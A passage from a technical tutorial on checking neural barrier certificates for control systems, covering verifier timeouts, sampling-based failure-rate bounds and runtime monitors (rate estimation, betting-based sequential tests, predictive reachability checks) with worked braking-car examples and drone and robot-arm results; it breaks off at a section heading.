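A real counterexample is a specific state at which anyone can evaluate the formula and get the wrong sign, but some programs also use the word for weaker results. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues split boxes down to a minimum size, treat every box that is still undecided as a violation, and add its centre to the training data. This is sensible for training, since extra samples in a doubtful place do little harm, but an undecided box doesn't prove that the condition is violated.

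An undecided box may contain no state that violates the condition. For example, B = d − v²/10 is a valid barrier when the brakes can decelerate at 5 m/s². In the box with distances of 40 to 41 metres and speeds of 19 to 20 m/s, full braking gives B' = −v + v = 0, but interval arithmetic puts B' between −1 and 1. B lies between 0 and 4.9, so the computed range for B' + B is −1 to 5.9. Because that range includes negative values, the box stays undecided, even though the condition holds at every state in it.

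### Why a timeout is evidence for neither side

A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true claim. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues describe their branch-and-bound method as sound but not complete, and note that a barrier may be valid even if the method fails to verify it.

The car's barrier for brakes of 6 m/s² shows that such a method can fail to prove a true claim, even one that takes a single line of algebra to prove. The branch-and-bound verifier described earlier passes a region if B is negative throughout or if the sum is at least zero throughout. Full braking makes B' zero here, so the sum equals B. Any region that the boundary passes through, however small, contains both positive and negative values of B, so it fails both tests. The verifier can't find a counterexample either, because none exists. Each time it halves the width of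 its boxes, the number of undecided boxes along the boundary roughly doubles, and this continues until time runs out.

Adding a margin fixes this. With the same brakes, the more cautious barrier d − v²/9 gives B' = v/3 under full braking. At 20 m/s, the sum on the boundary is therefore 6.67 instead of zero, so the verifier can easily pass small boxes there.

Complete methods can time out too, because completeness doesn't limit how long the search takes. Zhang and colleagues' exact method ran out of time on one of the spacecraft networks. Timeouts also depend on the tool. In the tests by Vertovec and colleagues, dReal timed out twice on barriers that bound propagation proved valid, so an engineer who took those timeouts as a bad sign would have discarded valid barriers. But a timeout is just as possible when the barrier has a small violation that the search has not yet found. A useful report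 of a timeout therefore includes the verifier, the network, the hardware and the time limit.

### What to do after a timeout

It makes sense to search for a counterexample first, because a single one makes further attempts to prove that barrier pointless. The undecided regions are the place to start, since the verifier has already ruled out violations everywhere else. From a state in or near such a region, gradient descent can move towards lower values of the sum. For the original barrier with brakes of 5 m/s², a search could start at 60 metres and 15 m/s, where the sum is 38.75, and move towards shorter distances and higher speeds. The state at 36 metres and 20 m/s is a counterexample, because the sum there is −0.67 while B is still 2.67.

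If the search finds nothing, the bounds in the undecided regions can help indicate whether a violation exists, because they approach the true values as the regions shrink. If the lower bound on the sum stays well below zero in regions where B is not negative, there is probably a real violation nearby. If it rises towards zero, the barrier may be valid but have almost no margin.

Another verifier may succeed where the first failed, because different methods fail for different reasons. In Alavi and colleagues' experiments, some competing methods ran out of memory, which a longer time limit would not have fixed. If both verifiers are proving the same formula, the second only needs to check the regions that the first left undecided.

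If no verifier finishes, the engineer can train a network that is easier to verify. One way is the penalty on boundary pieces. Another is to require a margin during training. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues add a margin of 0.05 to their loss and note that it makes the safe region smaller. A third is the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, which they contrast with FOSSIL, a tool that often goes through many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 passes through the data. The difficulty then is getting the training to converge. The retrained network is also a different function, so nothing the verifier proved about the old one carries over.

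A smaller claim may also be enough. The car in the example can only slow down, so a proof for speeds up to 10 m/s covers any car that starts at 10 m/s or less. A machine that can accelerate would need a speed limiter, or it could leave the region the proof covers. The engineer could also verify one particular policy, or prove safety for ten minutes instead of forever.

Whatever the result, the engineer should record which regions the verifier has proved, because a percentage alone can mislead. With brakes of 5 m/s², the rate condition for B = d − v²/12 holds in about 98% of the claimed safe region, but that 98% includes the state at 38 metres and 20 m/s, from which the car crashes. A map of the proved regions is more useful, because the rate condition limits how fast B can fall until the machine enters an undecided region.

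The map also shows where to spend the remaining time. Undecided regions on the boundary come first, even though the boundary is often the hardest part to verify, because a boundary proof like SEEV's is enough for safety even if parts of the interior remain undecided.

### Guarantees from random samples

Without a proof, an engineer can still make a precise statement about how often the machine fails. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, derived a method for learned safe regions in general. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial, present it for learned barriers too. It has three steps:

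1. Choose a probability distribution over the claimed safe region and draw N starting states from it independently.
2. Simulate the machine from each state for a fixed time T, and count the k runs that reach an unsafe state.
3. Choose a small number β, such as one in a million, and find the smallest ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. The engineer can then state, with confidence at least 1 − β, that a new run from the same distribution has at most probability ε of failing within time T.

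If no run fails, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.1% with β = 10⁻⁶ takes 13,809 runs, and lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises this only to 36,823. The number of runs does not depend on how many state variables there are or how large the network is, which makes the method attractive where proofs time out.

For the barrier d − v²/12 with brakes of 5 m/s², about 2.5% of the claimed safe region leads to a crash even under full braking. With uniform sampling, about 25 of 1,000 runs would crash. With β at one in a million, the bound on the crash rate would be about 5.7% after 1,000 runs and about 2.7% after 100,000. More runs bring the bound closer to the true rate, and any drop below that rate would be temporary.

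To do better, the engineer has to claim fewer states. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts an estimated error from the learned function, so a state needs a higher value to count as safe. If the engineer subtracts 6.67 from the car's barrier, the car has enough room to stop from every state still in the claimed region, at speeds up to 20 m/s, and all the runs succeed. The rate condition still fails on the new boundary, because B decreases even under full braking whenever the car is moving. The car leaves the smaller region but stops before the wall. Sampling whole runs can therefore support a safety claim that cannot be proved with this barrier.

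Lin and Bansal show how much tolerating a few failures can enlarge the region a safety guarantee covers. In a simulation of three vehicles avoiding each other, with nine state variables, they lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, and the volume of the covered region rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The permitted failure rate also rose 26-fold, so whether this is a good trade depends on how serious a collision would be.

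All of these guarantees are averages over the chosen distribution. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about conformal prediction, which Lin and Bansal proved equivalent for this purpose. Its coverage is "marginal", meaning it holds on average and not at each state. A driver who always starts braking at 38 metres and 20 m/s crashes every time, although the failure rate over the whole region is 2.5%. The guarantees also depend on the simulator being accurate. If the simulated brakes slowed the car at 6 m/s², none of the runs would fail.

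The engineer must also fix the barrier and the region before drawing the samples. Trying ten regions on the same samples and keeping the best gives ten chances of a misleading result. Dividing β by ten corrects for this and requires few extra runs.

Sampling can also test the barrier conditions. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) draw held-out states for each condition and compute a threshold for the size of the violation. With confidence 1 − β, the violation exceeds this threshold at no more than a fraction ε of states. If a threshold is positive, they retrain the barrier with that amount as a margin. This guarantee about states is weaker than one about runs, because a run passes through many states and can crash after one stretch of violations.

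A guarantee requires more samples if it reuses the training samples than if it uses fresh ones. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives 2(ln(1/β) + m)/ε as a sufficient number of samples for a method that adjusts the last part of the network on them, where m is the number of variables it adjusts. With 65 variables and the same ε and β as before, this is about 158,000 samples, compared with 13,809 fresh samples with no failures.

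Samples can prove the condition between them if the engineer knows how fast the sum can change. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the sum under full braking is 13.33, and it falls by exactly 1 for each metre closer to the wall. One evaluation therefore proves the condition at that speed for every distance from 50 metres down to 36.67 metres. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe a method that does this for a ball around each sampled state. Covering a region with such balls again makes the number of states to check grow exponentially.

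### When to stop trying

A counterexample confirmed by an exact check is a good reason to stop trying to prove that barrier. Without one, the engineer can watch the number of undecided regions. If it is falling, the recent rate gives a rough estimate of the time left. If it keeps doubling with each round of splitting and the lower bounds move slowly towards zero, more time is unlikely to help, and the barrier needs a larger margin.

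The evidence needed also depends on the application. A warehouse robot that moves at walking pace may need only a proof for low speeds, or a sampled failure rate below an agreed figure. A sampled rate is harder to accept where one failure could kill someone, particularly if nobody knows how often the machine will start from difficult states.

It can also make sense to stop the computation when the model is the larger source of uncertainty. If the brakes might give anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the car needs between 33 and 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. An afternoon of braking tests on a wet road might narrow that range, whereas another week of computing with an assumed 6 m/s² would not.

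## Monitoring the barrier from observed states alone

An engineer who doubts the model can check the barrier on the real machine instead. The simplest monitors need only the barrier network and a stream of measured states. They compute B at each state and track how it changes, without a formula for the dynamics. If a wet road weakens the brakes, the measured states already reflect this. But such a monitor can check a state only after the machine has reached it.

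### Estimating the rate of change

Yu and colleagues designed a monitor called CertPM (Certificate Policy Monitor) for machines that move without randomness. It raises an alarm at an observed state in any of these cases:

- The state is unsafe.
- The state is an initial state, but B is negative there.
- B is negative, so the machine has left the claimed safe region.
- B is zero or more, but the estimated B' plus B is negative.

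The estimate of B' comes from two successive observations, x₀ at time t₀ and x₁ at time t₁:

estimated B' = (B(x₁) − B(x₀)) / (t₁ − t₀)

The monitor can check the rate condition at x₀ only after it observes x₁, so this alarm always comes at least one observation late.

The car with the faulty barrier B = d − v²/12 shows the delay. Suppose it brakes fully at 5 m/s² from 38 metres and 20 m/s, and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. The rate condition holds until 0.59 seconds. At 0.6 seconds the true sum B' + B is −0.02, but the estimate is 0.03, so the monitor raises no alarm. The estimate for 0.7 seconds is −0.17, but the monitor can't compute it until 0.8 seconds. By then the car is 23.6 metres from the wall and needs 25.6 metres to stop.

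Yu and colleagues state a bound on the error of the estimate:

ε = ½ Δt (C_B L_f + C_f L_B) C_f

Δt is the time between observations, C_f is the highest speed at which the state moves, and C_B is the largest size of B's gradient. L_f and L_B limit how much the dynamics and the gradient, respectively, can change per unit of distance between two states. Rickard, Abate and Margellos prove a closely related bound in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025). B' is the gradient multiplied by the velocity of the state, so it can change by at most C_B L_f + C_f L_B per unit of distance. Since the state moves at a speed of at most C_f, B' can change by at most C_f(C_B L_f + C_f L_B) per second. The factor of ½ appears because the estimate is the average of B' over the interval, and the moments in the interval are on average Δt/2 after its start.

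Rickard and colleagues' bound is twice as large because it covers the worst moment between two observations. They subtract it as a margin because a machine could otherwise violate the condition between two samples that both satisfy it.

These bounds can be very loose. For the fully braking car at speeds up to 20 m/s, Yu and colleagues' formula bounds the error at 7.1 when observations are 0.1 seconds apart, while the actual error is 0.04. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take an observation every 1.4 milliseconds. At that rate, a distance sensor that is off by up to a centimetre could shift the estimate by 14, compared with 0.2 at 0.1-second intervals, so observing more often does not always help. The formula also requires C_f and L_f, two constants of the dynamics that the engineer may not know. The monitor can run without them, but the engineer then cannot calculate a guaranteed error.

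### Estimating the time left

PredPM (Predictive Policy Monitor), from the same paper, is meant to give earlier warnings. It estimates how soon the machine could enter an unsafe state, how soon B could become negative, and how soon the rate condition could fail.

For each estimate, PredPM starts from the machine's current position and velocity and assumes the machine can accelerate by any amount up to a physical limit. It then uses gradient descent to search for the accelerations that would cause the event soonest. If the resulting time is below a threshold set by the user, the monitor raises an alarm. The paper's text describes this rule, but its formula reverses the inequality. With all three thresholds at zero, PredPM is equivalent to CertPM.

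Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and its acceleration limit is 5 m/s² in either direction. The soonest it could hit the wall is in 2 seconds, by speeding up as hard as it can. An alarm with a 2-second threshold therefore goes off at this point, when the car can still stop with 10 metres to spare.

The same threshold causes alarms in harmless runs. A car that brakes fully from 55 metres stops 15 metres short of the wall, but on the way the estimate falls to 1.7 seconds. PredPM does not use the policy, so its estimate includes the possibility that the car suddenly speeds up, even while the policy is braking.

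### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues used both monitors to improve the delivery drone described earlier. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) introduced the method used to train the drone's policy and barrier. The method does not need an accurate model, and it achieved nearly 100% safety in that paper's simulations.

The repair starts with 1,000 simulated flights, each with 1,200 states observed 0.1 seconds apart. The monitor saves the states it flags. The program then sorts them into initial states, unsafe states and states where B ≥ 0, and retrains both networks on them with the usual three-part loss. For comparison, Yu and colleagues retrained the policy using a simple monitor that flags only unsafe states. The table shows averages over 50 further flights. The three PredPM thresholds, in seconds, apply to unsafe states, negative B and the rate condition, in that order.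 A negative threshold allows mild violations.

| Monitor used for retraining | Time outside the unsafe set | Time the rate condition held | Time with B ≥ 0 | Flagged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | 93.99% | 45.38% | 87.03% | – |
| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | – | – | 878 |
| CertPM | 99.13% | 90.66% | 100% | 548 |
| PredPM (0, 0, −1) | 99.06% | 90.11% | 100% | 146 |
| PredPM (0, 1, −5) | 98.67% | 90.12% | 100% | 355 |
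| PredPM (2, 2, 0) | 99.09% | 91.67% | 100% | 1,000 |

Retraining with CertPM cut the time in the unsafe set from 6.01% to 0.87%, while retraining with the simple monitor cut it only to 3.39%. The barrier therefore helped find useful training states that had not yet led to a collision. CertPM flagged fewer states than the simple monitor, even though its rules cover every state the simple monitor flags and more, so the counts are a poor guide to how often each monitor would raise an alarm.

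After retraining with CertPM, B was never negative in the test flights, but the drone still spent 0.87% of the time in unsafe states. The retrained barrier must therefore have classified those states as safe, which violates condition 2. An alarm based only on the sign of B would have missed every remaining safety violation.

For the ship, whose policy was already close to 100% safe, Yu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and retrained only the barrier. They monitored 15,000 runs in a first round and another 20,000 in a second, and the retrained barrier had far fewer violations. They do not guarantee that retraining will improve a policy, and they recommend starting with one that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

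### Nuisance alarms

The rate condition failed 54.62% of the time for the original drone. This suggests that CertPM, used as a live alarm, would flag at least 655 of the 1,200 states in a two-minute flight, or more than five per second. The drone was in an unsafe state only 6.01% of the time, so even if CertPM flagged every unsafe state, at least 89% of the flagged states would not be unsafe.

The rate condition does fail at these states, apart from borderline cases caused by the estimate, so most of these alarms are not strictly false. They are still a nuisance to an operator who wants to know about collisions. Some may be useful early warnings, but the operator cannot tell which, and a drone that stopped at every alarm would hardly fly.

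Retraining reduces the problem, but the rate condition still holds only 90.66% of the time, so CertPM would flag about 112 states per flight, or nearly one per second.

The three kinds of alarm can trigger different responses. Yu and colleagues consider a failure of the rate condition less serious than a negative B or an unsafe state, and suggest a lower PredPM threshold for it. In the flights they plotted, the estimated time until B became negative reached zero before the estimated time until the drone reached an unsafe state. It may therefore make sense to stop the machine when B is about to become negative, and only record rate failures for later retraining.

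### A different kind of barrier for noisy machines

Gusty wind can briefly move B the wrong way even if the barrier is valid, so one such step is weak evidence that the barrier is invalid. For machines exposed to disturbances like this, Cao and colleagues designed a monitor that combines evidence from many steps. It uses a different kind of barrier, on which low values are safe and unsafe states have B ≥ 1.

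| | Barriers so far | Barriers for noisy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Safe side | B ≥ 0 | B close to 0 |
| Unsafe states | B < 0 | B ≥ 1 |
| Condition on motion | B must not fall too fast | B must not rise on average |
| What a valid barrier proves | The machine never becomes unsafe | The chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most B at the start |

The barrier B is never negative here, and time is discrete. If B is valid and equals 0.02 at the starting state, the machine has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

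Cao and colleagues set their learned barriers to exactly 1 outside the safe set, so the requirement on unsafe states holds automatically. The remaining test is whether B rises on average.

### Measuring evidence with bets

Let δ be the change in B from one step to the next. If the barrier is valid, the average of δ is zero or less, whatever has happened so far. The monitor starts with an evidence score M of 1. Before each step, it chooses a number λ ≥ 0, using only the states it has already observed. After the step, it multiplies M by 1 + λδ. After t steps, the score is

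M = (1 + λ₀δ₁)(1 + λ₁δ₂) … (1 + λₜ₋₁δₜ)

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such scores in terms of gambling. M is the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting that B will rise, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the barrier were valid. λ is the size of the bet. If the gambler becomes rich, that is good evidence that the barrier is not valid.

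The score must not become negative, and keeping λ at or below 1/B is enough to ensure this because B cannot fall below zero, so δ is never below −B.

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the engineer is willing to accept. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. If the barrier is valid, each factor 1 + λδ averages at most 1, so M also averages at most 1 after any number of steps. This remains true if the monitor stops at the first alarm, since stopping is the same as setting λ to zero from then on.
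2. Let p be the probability of an alarm. The runs with an alarm have a score of at least 1/α, so they contribute at least p/α to the average. The other runs contribute at least zero.
3. The average is at most 1, so p/α ≤ 1, and therefore p ≤ α.

This result, known as Ville's inequality, allows the monitor to check the score after every step, which an ordinary significance test does not. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that such a test needs a sample size chosen in advance and that looking at the result early makes it invalid. Running a separate 5% test at each of 400 steps would raise 20 false alarms on average.

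The real false-alarm rate is often well below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap, which has three parts: how far M overshoots the threshold, how much M loses on average before an alarm, and the evidence left over in runs that never reach the threshold.

The bound applies to one run, because the monitor resets M to 1 at the start of each. Over 1,000 runs with a valid barrier and α = 0.05, the monitor could raise up to 50 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, the engineer can divide α by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. If M grows by a steady percentage per step, it takes about 2.5 times as long to reach the higher threshold and trigger an alarm.

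### Betting the maximum amount

The simplest strategy is always to choose the largest safe bet, λ = 1/B. Each factor then becomes the new B divided by the old one, and all the values in between cancel:

M = B(now) / B(start)

In this direct version, the monitor raises an alarm when B reaches B(start)/α. With α = 0.05, a run that starts at B = 0.02 triggers an alarm at 0.4, before B reaches the level of 1 that marks unsafe states. A run that starts at B = 0.10 triggers an alarm only at 2.0, so if B is exactly 1 outside the safe set, the machine can become unsafe without an alarm.

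If B is 0.10 at the starting state, a valid barrier allows up to a 10% chance that the machine becomes unsafe, so one unsafe run is not enough evidence to reject the barrier at the 5% level (α = 0.05). The same is true for every starting state where B is above 0.05.

### Adapting the bets

Cao and colleagues instead adjust the bet to the recent behaviour of B. Their method builds on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, who used adaptive bets to estimate averages. The monitor keeps two running totals and updates them after each step:

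S = γS(previous) + δ

Q = γQ(previous) + δ²

It then bets λ = S/Q, or zero if S is negative, up to a limit of 1/B or 100, whichever is smaller. The ratio comes from a rule for growing money quickly over many bets. For small bets, log M grows per step by an average of roughly λ·mean(δ) − ½λ²·mean(δ²), which is largest when λ = mean(δ)/mean(δ²).

Suppose B has gone from 0.07 to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.10. With γ = 0.92, S is 0.0277 and Q is 0.00083, so S/Q is about 33. This is above the limit 1/B, which is 10, so the monitor's bet is 10. M then grows by 20% if B rises to 0.12 and shrinks by 20% if B falls to 0.08.

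If γ were 1, S would equal the current B minus the starting B, so a long early fall in B could hide a later rise. With γ = 0.92, the weight of an old step halves about every eight steps.

The main advantage is that the monitor can avoid betting while B falls. If B falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and then climbs to 0.40, the direct version ends with a score of 2. A monitor that bet nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb would reach 8. The adaptive rule would score somewhat less because it needs a few rising steps before it starts to bet. The false-alarm bound holds for any such strategy, since the proof only requires each bet to depend on past observations and stay within the limit.

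### Choosing how patient to be

If a run has a known maximum length of K steps, the engineer can vary the threshold over time. Cao and colleagues use aᴷ⁻ᵗ/α at step t, where a is a patience parameter.

With a above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α at the end, which suits a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off. In the default setting, K is 400 and K ln a is 4, so with α = 0.05 the threshold starts near 1,092, falls to about 148 halfway through and ends at 20. The false-alarm probability is still at most α.

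With a below 1, the threshold starts low, which favours early alarms but weakens the guarantee. The threshold is lowest at the first step, where it equals aᴷ⁻¹/α. Replacing 1/α with this value in the proof gives a false-alarm bound of α × a¹⁻ᴷ. For K = 400, K ln a = −1 and α = 0.05, this is 13.6%. Choosing a different curve does not avoid this tradeoff. Cao and colleagues show that if a threshold fixed in advance drops below 1/α at any step, the false-alarm probability exceeds α for some evidence process.

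### Results on simulated systems

Cao and colleagues tested both betting strategies on two valid barriers and two invalid ones. For each system, they simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table shows the results for α = 5% and a constant threshold of 20. "Starts above 5%" is the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs triggered an alarm.

| System | Barrier | Direct: starts above 5% | Direct: highest alarm rate | Adaptive: starts above 5% | Adaptive: highest alarm rate |
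|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable system | Valid | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator with an added push | Invalid | 18.1% | 100% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Oscillator with a learned policy and barrier | Invalid | 24.0% | 69.4% | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Both strategies stayed within the 5% limit on the valid barriers. On the invalid ones, adaptive betting detected a problem from far more starting states. The direct version worked best where B was very low at the start. On the pushed oscillator, it raised an alarm in every run that started at B = 0.001, where B only had to reach 0.02 to trigger one.

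The learned barrier in the last row was wrong from the beginning. Cao and colleagues confirmed this with a calculation at one state, where B was at most 0.1266 but its average at the next step was at least 0.1328. The adaptive monitor still needed about 300 steps to gather enough evidence, which corresponds to M growing by only about 1% per step. It raised no alarms in runs limited to 100 steps.

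The pushed oscillator had the opposite problem. Its barrier was valid until a random push began at step 100. With the default patience setting, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of a million runs, but no run left the safe set. The alarms were correct, because B did rise on average after the push began. But stopping the system at an alarm would have ended nearly half of the runs for no safety benefit. Retraining the barrier removed the alarms.

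In the system with the learned policy, 42.88% of runs became unsafe without intervention. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.69%, preventing slightly less than half of the unsafe runs. Retraining the policy and the barrier together reduced the unsafe share to 0.04%.

### Stopping a faulty robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They trained one barrier per task on 20 fault-free runs and some artificial unsafe states.

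They then introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's movement commands, and one of these also blocked very small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. Each fault was tested in 30 runs, ten per task, and each run lasted up to 300 steps (15 seconds). When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

| Fault | Unsafe runs without stopping | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs with stopping |
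|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 25 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small movements blocked | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 20 | 24 | 7 |
| All faults (180 runs) | 83 | 137 | 19 |

Stopping at the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 and the number of completed tasks from 12 (6.67%) to 10 (5.56%). Stopping would usually reduce completions by more, but here the faults had already ruined almost every task. All 12 completed tasks occurred under the 10-newton push, which never drove the arm out of the workspace, though half of the runs with that push triggered an alarm. Across all the faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace without stopping.

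In most of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace before the monitor could accumulate enough evidence. In the bowl task under the two larger rotations and the drawer task under the 25-newton push, this often happened within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. Stopping worked well when the arm moved out more slowly. In one wine-bottle run with commands rotated by 180°, the alarm came at step 154, and without it the arm would have left the workspace at step 206.

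Cao and colleagues chose an impatient threshold for the robot, with α = 0.1 and K ln a = −1. The false-alarm bound they accepted was therefore

0.1 × e^(299/300) ≈ 0.27

or about 27% per run, instead of 10% with a constant threshold. In return, the monitor caught more of the dangerous runs. With the constant threshold, 40 of the 180 runs would have become unsafe despite the stop, and with the patient setting K ln a = 4, 65 would have.

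The real false-alarm rate was probably much lower than 27%, since none of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 9.5%, so 30 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

Repairing the policy helped much more than stopping alone. Cao and colleagues used three extra runs for each combination of task and fault to estimate how the arm was distorting its commands, and then corrected for the distortion. With the correction, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks, and only one run became unsafe.

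The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step, and a new step began every 50 milliseconds. But the barrier used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras, and estimation errors would affect B.

### What silence shows

If CertPM raises no alarm, the machine has passed the checks at the states the monitor observed, up to the error in the estimated rate. This does not show that the machine would pass at states it did not visit, or that it will pass at the next state.

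The absence of an alarm from the sequential test is even weaker evidence. The barrier condition may hold along the path, or it may fail before M reaches the threshold. In every oscillator run with the learned barrier, the monitor raised no alarm during the first 100 steps, although the barrier was invalid.

The false-alarm bound does not limit how often the monitor misses a violation. A monitor that always sets λ to zero keeps M at 1, so it never raises an alarm. It satisfies the bound for every α but misses every violation. Choosing α = 0.05 therefore does not mean that the monitor catches 95% of invalid barriers. De la Peña and colleagues' formula has a separate term for missed detections, which can be calculated when the alternative to the valid barrier is a specific probability model, but an engineer rarely knows in advance exactly how a barrier will fail.

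Even a perfect test of the barrier condition would not warn of every accident, because a valid barrier with B = 0.10 at the start allows the machine to become unsafe in up to 10% of runs. Cao and colleagues accept that a machine may move towards the unsafe region without triggering an alarm, as long as its behaviour remains consistent with the barrier.

An engineer can learn how many dangerous runs a monitor will miss only by testing it, for example by introducing faults on purpose. In the robot test, 19 of the 83 runs that would have become unsafe still did so (about 23%). That figure applies only to the six faults and three tasks tested, and the results for individual faults ranged from 0 of 12 to 7 of 20.

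## Verifying the states just ahead while the system runs

A monitor that uses only observed states cannot check a condition at a state until the machine has reached it. Warning earlier requires a model to predict the states ahead. Henzinger and colleagues presented a predictive monitor at a conference on runtime verification in September 2025. At every observation, it computes a region containing all the states the machine could reach within the next few seconds, and checks the barrier only in that region.

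The monitor needs the barrier network, the dynamics and the limits on the control input. It treats the policy as a black box, so the policy can be a network far too large to analyse.

### Enclosing the reachable states

Suppose the car is 80 metres from the wall, approaching it at 20 m/s, and can brake at any rate from 0 to 5 m/s². One second later, it is 60 metres away at 20 m/s if it coasted, or 62.5 metres away at 15 m/s if it braked fully. Any other braking leaves it between these values, so a box of distances from 60 to 62.5 metres and speeds from 15 to 20 m/s contains every possible state at that moment.

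The box also contains the state 62.5 metres at 20 m/s, which is impossible because the car would have had to brake without slowing down. The proof requires the box to contain every state the car can reach. Extra states like this one don't undermine it, but they can cause needless alarms.

The monitor repeats this for each moment up to its *lookahead*, the length of time it checks in advance, and joins the results into one region. Henzinger and colleagues call this region a cone because it widens with time. The car's possible distances span 2.5 metres after one second and 40 metres after four.

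Bounding the reachable states can take little computation. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single simulation can produce a box that contains all the reachable states, even under bounded disturbances. The simulated system has twice as many state variables as the machine, one set for the lower corner of the box and one for the upper.

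For some systems the extra states accumulate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, call this the wrapping effect. It occurs when a program encloses the reachable states in a simple shape, moves that shape forward and then encloses the result again. For example, the smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45° is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosing one is 16 times as wide. More flexible shapes fit the reachable states more closely but take longer to compute.

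### From the cone to a verdict

In the general scheme, a verifier checks the barrier conditions throughout the cone. Henzinger and colleagues also give an algorithm for ReLU barriers that does less work:

1. Extend the cone step by step, and test whether each new part contains an unsafe state. If the cone reaches the full lookahead without meeting one, report a pass.
2. Otherwise, take one unsafe state in the cone. As in SEEV, search the line between it and the current state for a linear piece that the boundary B = 0 passes through.
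3. Check the barrier conditions in that piece.
4. Check the neighbouring pieces, but leave those outside the cone for later.
5. Extend the cone by another step, check the pieces it now touches, and continue up to the full lookahead.

If any check fails, the monitor raises an alarm, and a *fallback controller* (a simpler, trusted controller or a stop procedure) takes over.

The valid one-unit barrier from the SEEV example, B = d − 2v − 2 max(0, v − 10), illustrates the loop. The car is again 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the lookahead is 4.2 seconds. A coasting car would reach the wall after 4 seconds, so the cone contains an unsafe state. The search finds that the boundary runs through the piece where the unit is on, and the cone also extends into the neighbouring piece, below 10 m/s. Both pieces pass, as they did in the offline proof, so the monitor raises no alarm.

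At 90 metres the car could cover at most 84 metres in 4.2 seconds. The monitor would then stop after step 1.

### How far ahead each check must look

The machine keeps moving while a check runs. Let ε be the time between observations, and let h be how many seconds ahead the engineer wants assurance, such as the time the car needs to stop. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes in less than ε. A pass at time t then guarantees that the barrier conditions hold along the machine's path until time t + h.

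The car needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. With an observation every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover 4.2 seconds:

- At 10.0 seconds, the monitor observes the car and starts a check that covers the time up to 14.2 seconds.
- By 10.1 seconds, the result is ready, and the monitor starts the next check.
- By 10.2 seconds, the next result replaces it.

The monitor may therefore have to rely on the first result until 10.2 seconds. That result covers the car until 14.2 seconds, so if the second check fails, the alarm still comes with the full 4 seconds left. One ε allows for the computation and the other for the wait until the next result.

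The theorem also requires that the cone contain every state the machine can reach, and that the verifier pass a region only if the conditions hold throughout it. Before the machine starts, the engineer has to verify its first ε + h seconds, because no earlier check covers them. After one check fails, the verdict stays negative, even if later checks would pass.

The method can still work when checks are slow. Henzinger and colleagues suggest starting a new check at each interval on a separate processor thread. If a check can take up to 0.3 seconds, for example, three can run at once. By the same reasoning as before, each would have to cover 4ε + h, or 4.4 seconds.

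Observing less often is another option, but it lengthens the lookahead faster. With an observation every 0.5 seconds, each check can take up to 0.5 seconds but must cover 5 seconds. The larger cone will probably touch more pieces of the barrier, which uses up some of the time gained.

### What a pass guarantees

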